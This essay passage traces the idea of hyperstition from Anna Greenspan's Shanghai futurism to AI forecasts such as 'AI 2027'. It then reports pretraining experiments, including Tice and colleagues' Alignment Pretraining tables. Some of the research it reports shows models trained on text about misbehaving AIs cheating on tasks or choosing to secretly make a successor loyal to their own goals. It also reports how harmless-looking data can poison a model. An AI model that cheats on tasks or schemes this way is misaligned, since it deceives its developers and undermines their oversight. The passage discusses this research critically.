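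In the 2016 conversation, which also included the novelist Anil Menon and the historian of science Kavita Philip, Greenspan mostly asks the questions. She asks whether it is time to stop describing China and India as catching up with the West, and whether "leapfrogging", the skipping of stages that people often see in the spread of mobile phones, undermines or supports that picture. In her main comment on fiction, she admires Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* for avoiding the political allegory of much Chinese science fiction and for being very local without being tied to a place. She does not mention hyperstition or claim that such novels influence what people build.

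Wasserstrom mentions a story fragment from 1902 in which the reformer Liang Qichao imagined China hosting a world's fair, which it did in 2010. Menon describes an early Indian story, set in 1945, about a young nationalist who imagines a free India. India became independent in 1947. Neither says the fiction caused the event, and with so many stories about the future, a few are bound to come close by luck. Menon also insists that no writer can control how readers respond, which is a problem for anyone hoping to write a hyperstition on purpose.

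By 2014 Greenspan thought one phase of Shanghai's futurism was over. That August, the last of Pudong's three tallest towers reached its full height of 632 metres. The three had been promoted as symbols of the past, the present and the future, which she calls a PR trope. The countdown clocks from before Expo had disappeared, and there was no new megaproject to look forward to. She wrote that the future had become "closer and more unpredictable".

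"Future Mutation", an essay by Suzanne Livingston and Greenspan in the same volume as *Templexity*, describes a future that arrived in this less planned way. In 2004 a Taiwanese company released a chip that made mobile phones cheap and easy to produce. Small factories, many of them family businesses, began copying famous brands, then added features of their own. By the time of the essay, hundreds of millions of these phones were in use across Asia, Africa and beyond. The industry, known as *shanzhai*, worked outside corporate and government rules, and the essay mentions no official vision behind it. Livingston and Greenspan argue that people tend not to notice when the future arrives. If so, large changes can happen without an image of the future, and Dongtan suggests that having one isn't enough to bring them about.

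The essay also contains a forecast: "Soon, no doubt, there will be a 3D printer in every home." There was much hype about home 3D printing at the time, but most homes still do not have a 3D printer.

### Sinofuturism and Chinese AI

Sinofuturism is the idea, found in theory and art, that China is where the future is arriving. In the extract from *Shanghai Future*, Greenspan says that people who want a symbol of it come to Pudong. In 2017 she held a screening and discussion on Sinofuturism in Shanghai with the artist Lawrence Lek and Steve Goodman, whom Fisher had named as a contributor to the Hyperstition blog. The three later co-wrote a chapter, "Sinofuturism and AI".

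Virginia Conn, in *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction*, objects that Sinofuturism is largely something Western observers have applied to China from outside. She contrasts it with Afrofuturism, which Black artists and writers developed themselves. The criticism partly fits Greenspan, who studied in Canada and England. But she has lived in Shanghai for more than two decades, and much of her evidence comes from walking its streets.

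The chapter with Lek and Goodman appears in Urbanomic's *Machine Decision is Not Final* (2025), a collection on Chinese AI that Greenspan edited with Bogna Konior, Benjamin Bratton and Amy Ireland. She also wrote one of its chapters, "Cultivating Intelligence", alone. Urbanomic published an extract from what seems to be an earlier version, named after the Confucian philosopher Mou Zongsan. It begins with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who feared that machines would carry out instructions too literally. He explained the danger with stories about magic, such as the one about the sorcerer's apprentice whose enchanted broom floods the house.

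Greenspan traces these fears to the Abrahamic religions, in which the story of Adam and Eve ties knowledge to disobedience. She asks what AI ethics would become if it started from a different view of the cosmos. This is a good question about why people imagine some futures and neglect others, but it cannot settle whether the danger is real. According to a footnote to the extract, Mark Fisher had described Y2K as this kind of literalness, and the two-digit programs would have failed in any culture.

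An excerpt from the book in Big Think (2025) discusses claims of a natural Chinese sympathy for AI. Big Think credits the four editors as a group, but the excerpt may come from the introduction, which is by Greenspan and Konior. Some writers say that China fears AI less because Daoists and Buddhists were used to the idea of living alongside other intelligent beings. But the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, warns against "clever machines", so Daoism can support either attitude. The excerpt adds that arguments for such a sympathy "can easily serve national business interests and bolster geopolitical aspirations".

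That warning also applies to *The Power of Spectacle*. Greenspan argued there that Western philosophers since Plato have distrusted appearances, while Chinese thought is more at ease with illusion, and that "China loves a good show". This argument could be useful to officials who don't want people to look behind the façade. It is also a doubtful explanation of Pudong, because by Greenspan's own account the planners were impressed by the monumental architecture they had seen in Europe and drew heavily on La Défense, the business district outside Paris.

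## Forecasts and stories about AI that may help bring about what they describe

In the 2010s the word hyperstition spread from the CCRU's circle into politics, mostly through accelerationism, a family of views holding that capitalist and technological change should be, or will be, intensified. On the left, Alex Williams, quoted by O'Sullivan, called in 2013 for "powerful visions" of a future after capitalism, which he said would work through hyperstition. Avanessian and Hennig wanted to separate left-wing hyperstitions, which build confidence and cohesion, from right-wing ones, which spread fear. This distinction is hard to maintain, because useful warnings also spread fear. Zoda (2021), in *Hyperstitional Communication and the Reactosphere*, traced the idea among neoreactionaries, an anti-democratic movement around Land and the programmer Curtis Yarvin. One of Zoda's cases is Roko's Basilisk,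 a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help build it. The threat would give anyone who took it seriously a reason to help build the AI.

Few people take it seriously, but talk about AI could make itself true in more ordinary ways. That talk can influence the people who fund, build and regulate AI, and it can end up in the text AI models learn from.

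### Forecasts that people act on

Moore's law is the older case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Chipmakers came to treat the forecast as a schedule. A new generation of chips needs machines, materials and software from many companies, each of which loses money if it is ready much too early or too late. They therefore all benefited from expecting the same date. From the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps of what suppliers would have to deliver and when.

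The forecast probably made the pace more regular, but this was possible only because engineers could keep shrinking transistors. When that became harder, progress slowed, although the industry had as much reason as ever to want the forecast to hold.

Confident predictions and large investments often fail to bring about the future they describe. Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days. One of them, Herbert Simon, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. An essay quoted on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 argues that technology billionaires have mistaken dystopian novels for instruction manuals. One of its examples is the $10 billion that Mark Zuckerberg spent on the metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. The novel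 may well have prompted the spending, but the spending did not get most people to live or work in a metaverse.

Expectations about AI also attract funding for attempts to prevent harm. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. So the same forecast of superhuman AI can attract both investors who want to build it and donors who fear it.

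"AI 2027" is a forecast that may help bring about what it describes. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which an American company automates its own research while racing a Chinese rival. In one ending the race continues and the AIs kill almost everyone, and in the other the company slows down and people keep control. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and team members gave a talk at OpenAI.

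The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna mocked the "AI 2027" scenario on their podcast. Their episode notes (Bender and Hanna, 2025, *AGI*) called it Sinophobic and described it as science fiction about the "inevitability" of artificial general intelligence. A related charge is that such stories feed the race they describe. An online discussion, *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, raises this charge about "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay series in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay ahead of China. The charge could also apply to "AI 2027", since an official who reads that China is only months behind may decide there is no time for caution.

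The scenario's writers can answer that they included an ending in which slowing down works. They have also argued against a race. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay, co-written by a Larsen who is apparently Thomas Larsen of "AI 2027", that called for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, with development taking perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Readers may still accept the forecast and ignore the advice.

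An invented game shows when that would matter. Two governments each choose to race or to go slowly. If both go slowly, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A government that races alone gets 3, and one that goes slowly while the other races gets 0. Let *q* be one government's estimate of the chance that the other will race. Going slowly is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q*, so going slowly is better as long as *q* is below 1/3. A convincing story that raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.5 on both sides would start a race that neither government wanted. A convincing story about a deal could prevent a race by keeping *q* below 1/3.

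But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and no forecast would change that. So the charge against "AI 2027" is strongest if governments would prefer mutual restraint but are unsure whether the other side will hold back. A call for a deal is also most likely to work in that situation.

OpenAI's target for automating its own research is both a forecast and a plan. In October 2025 the company said it would have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. A writer for The Information called this a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, with systems that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take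 a skilled researcher a few days. The system planned for 2028 would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI had a good deal of control over whether its forecast came true. It had refocused its entire research operation on the goal, according to AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. Meeting a target this way is ordinary planning, and calling it hyperstition would stretch the term to cover any plan that succeeded. For the forecast to count as hyperstition, announcing it would need to have some effect beyond the plan itself, such as attracting investors or leading rivals to bring their own dates forward.

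A company can also deliberately make its own forecast false. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough, and in the summer of 2026 it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. When it then restricted work on its Astra models in August, Astra's share of the computing power fell sharply, but increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Slowing one project may therefore do little to slow AI development overall.

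It is hard to show that any of these forecasts caused anything. Forecasters and investors may both be reacting to the same rapid progress, in which case investors would have put in the money anyway. It would be better evidence if a company changed its budget soon after a forecast appeared and cited the forecast, especially if a similar company that ignored it kept its old budget. Researchers could also give "AI 2027" to some officials and a different text to others, then compare how many in each group favour a deal with China.

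A 2023 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is weak evidence that warnings about AI can speed up its development. Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI, with doing more than anyone else to accelerate it. He may have been teasing, but he also said that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI, which would mean that warnings about AI helped create one of the companies building it.

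Nobody can rerun the past without Yudkowsky's essays, but researchers can do something similar with language models by training the same kind of model several times on different text.

### Stories that models learn from

A language model first learns to predict very large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. To predict the next line of a story about an AI, it must learn how AIs in such stories usually behave. Later, a developer puts an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant" before a user's question. If the training text contains many AIs that lie and resist being switched off, the model may have become more likely to produce the same behavior. Developers then use post-training, which rewards helpful and honest answers, to change these tendencies. How much of pretraining's influence remains is disputed.

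Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the worry widely known in March 2025 with *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (Turner, 2025). Turner argued that training a model to predict blog posts about AIs with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. It would then be misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers or users don't intend. Turner proposed measuring the effect in existing models, comparing remedies on a small scale, and then having a large AI company try the best ones. A reader suggested training a small model on gloomy documents to see whether it got worse. Someone, apparently Turner, replied that similar evidence already existed and that scattering such text through pretraining would be a more interesting test. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the effect was still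 "pretty hypothetical".

The existing evidence included an experiment at Anthropic, described in the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The researchers trained one version of the company's model Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks, and another on documents saying it never does. The first version cheated more on a hard task where cheating was tempting. Most of the difference disappeared after post-training that addressed the model's behaviour.

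Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the test requested in the reply to Turner's reader. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI using a blocklist that flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. For the others, they added millions of machine-written documents to the ordinary text, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in dangerous situations. In further versions, they added these documents only in the final billion tokens of training.

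To measure misalignment, the researchers asked 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, based on a passage in "AI 2027", the model has to design its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar material. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them, so these questions test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

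| Training text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

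The last column gives results for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

A model that guessed would give the misaligned answer half the time. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is therefore weak evidence that gloomy text makes models worse, since both figures are close to guessing and the textbook score did not change. The 74 per cent is much stronger evidence, because guessing cannot explain it. But that model's training included half a billion tokens about badly behaved AIs right at the end, which is very different from including some old science fiction among everything else on the web.

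The effect of good examples is large and carries over to the textbook questions. It may still be fairly narrow, because the added documents covered the same sorts of dilemma as the questions. On a standard personality test, the models hardly differed in traits such as agreeableness. A model may also pick the right answer on a test and still act differently during a long task.

After post-training, the model that had seen bad AIs throughout its training surprisingly gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text, 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. If they are right, gloomy stories about AI could even reduce misalignment, provided the model sees them early enough in training.

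The AI Futures Project expects post-training to matter much more than anything a model reads in pretraining. It points out that Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and very little like the Terminator. It also expects the influence of post-training to grow as companies spend more on training models to solve hard problems. The gap between 34 and 9 per cent is evidence against the idea that post-training erases everything learned earlier. But Tice and colleagues used fairly simple post-training, and its safety examples mostly addressed misuse by people, not deception or power-seeking by AIs. They also tested three publicly available models of similar size that had not been trained on the added documents. Under the same instruction, these models gave between 8 and 19 per cent misaligned answers. The models differ in other ways, but their scores suggest that better post-training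 might close much of the gap.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post replied that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations that post-training did not cover. That seems to me the best reason to keep worrying, and multiple-choice tests on small models cannot check it properly.

In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues found that two sets of fiction reduced misaligned answers much less than the documents about specific dilemmas did. For the first set, they rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kindly AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The second set was nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character with a special name. The researchers think that stories spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that small models cannot apply the lesson of a gentle story to a high-stakes choice.

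Some people are trying something like that under the CCRU's word, "hyperstition". Tice and colleagues thank Aaron Silverbook and a team called Hyperstition for hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs. The word had reached AI research by the time of Shanahan (2024), which describes two long conversations with chatbots that touched on Buddhism, hyperstition and the end of the world.

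Greenspan appears to have made no public statement about AI forecasts or this use of the word "hyperstition", although she helps direct a centre on AI and culture. People who use the word this way tend not to credit her. Tice and colleagues name Turner and three other writers on AI as their main influences. Zoda, one of the political writers, even credits Land with founding the CCRU.

### Filtering, adding or speaking openly

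If gloomy text does harm models, developers could remove it. In the experiment this helped, but much less than adding good examples did. A blocklist also catches only what developers thought to include. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans described training a model on Adolf Hitler's personal preferences, such as his favourite composer. The preferences looked harmless, and even a thorough safety check would have passed them, but the model began to identify as Hitler.

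Adding good examples takes little extra training, since half a billion tokens at the end produced most of the effect. It lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that someone with bad aims could use the same method to give a model bad values. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers deceiving people or seizing power, explain why it might, and then have it decide against doing so. Writing such documents requires first discussing what might go wrong.

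Some readers of Turner's essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, wanted writers and websites to take responsibility. One commenter urged forums to block the programs that collect training text. Another doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens. A third feared that people would use Turner's idea to dismiss anyone who warns about AI.

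The second reader has the stronger case on the numbers. An essay of 30,000 words comes to roughly 40,000 tokens, so matching the 5 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues added during pretraining would take about 125,000 such essays. A famous scenario has more weight than its length suggests, because other people summarise and argue about it, but it is still a tiny part of the training data.

The AI Futures Project makes the same argument in defence of its own writing, calling any one text "a drop in the ocean". The argument is good for training data but weak for human readers, because a few thousand officials, investors and engineers make many of the decisions about AI, and a single scenario can reach a large share of them.

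The AI Futures Project recommends that companies clean their training data if later experiments show a serious problem, instead of asking everyone else to stop discussing the risks. This seems right, because companies choose what their models learn from and can leave a document out of training while people can still read it. If everyone else stopped discussing the risks, readers would lose the warning, and models would still have decades of older stories to learn from.
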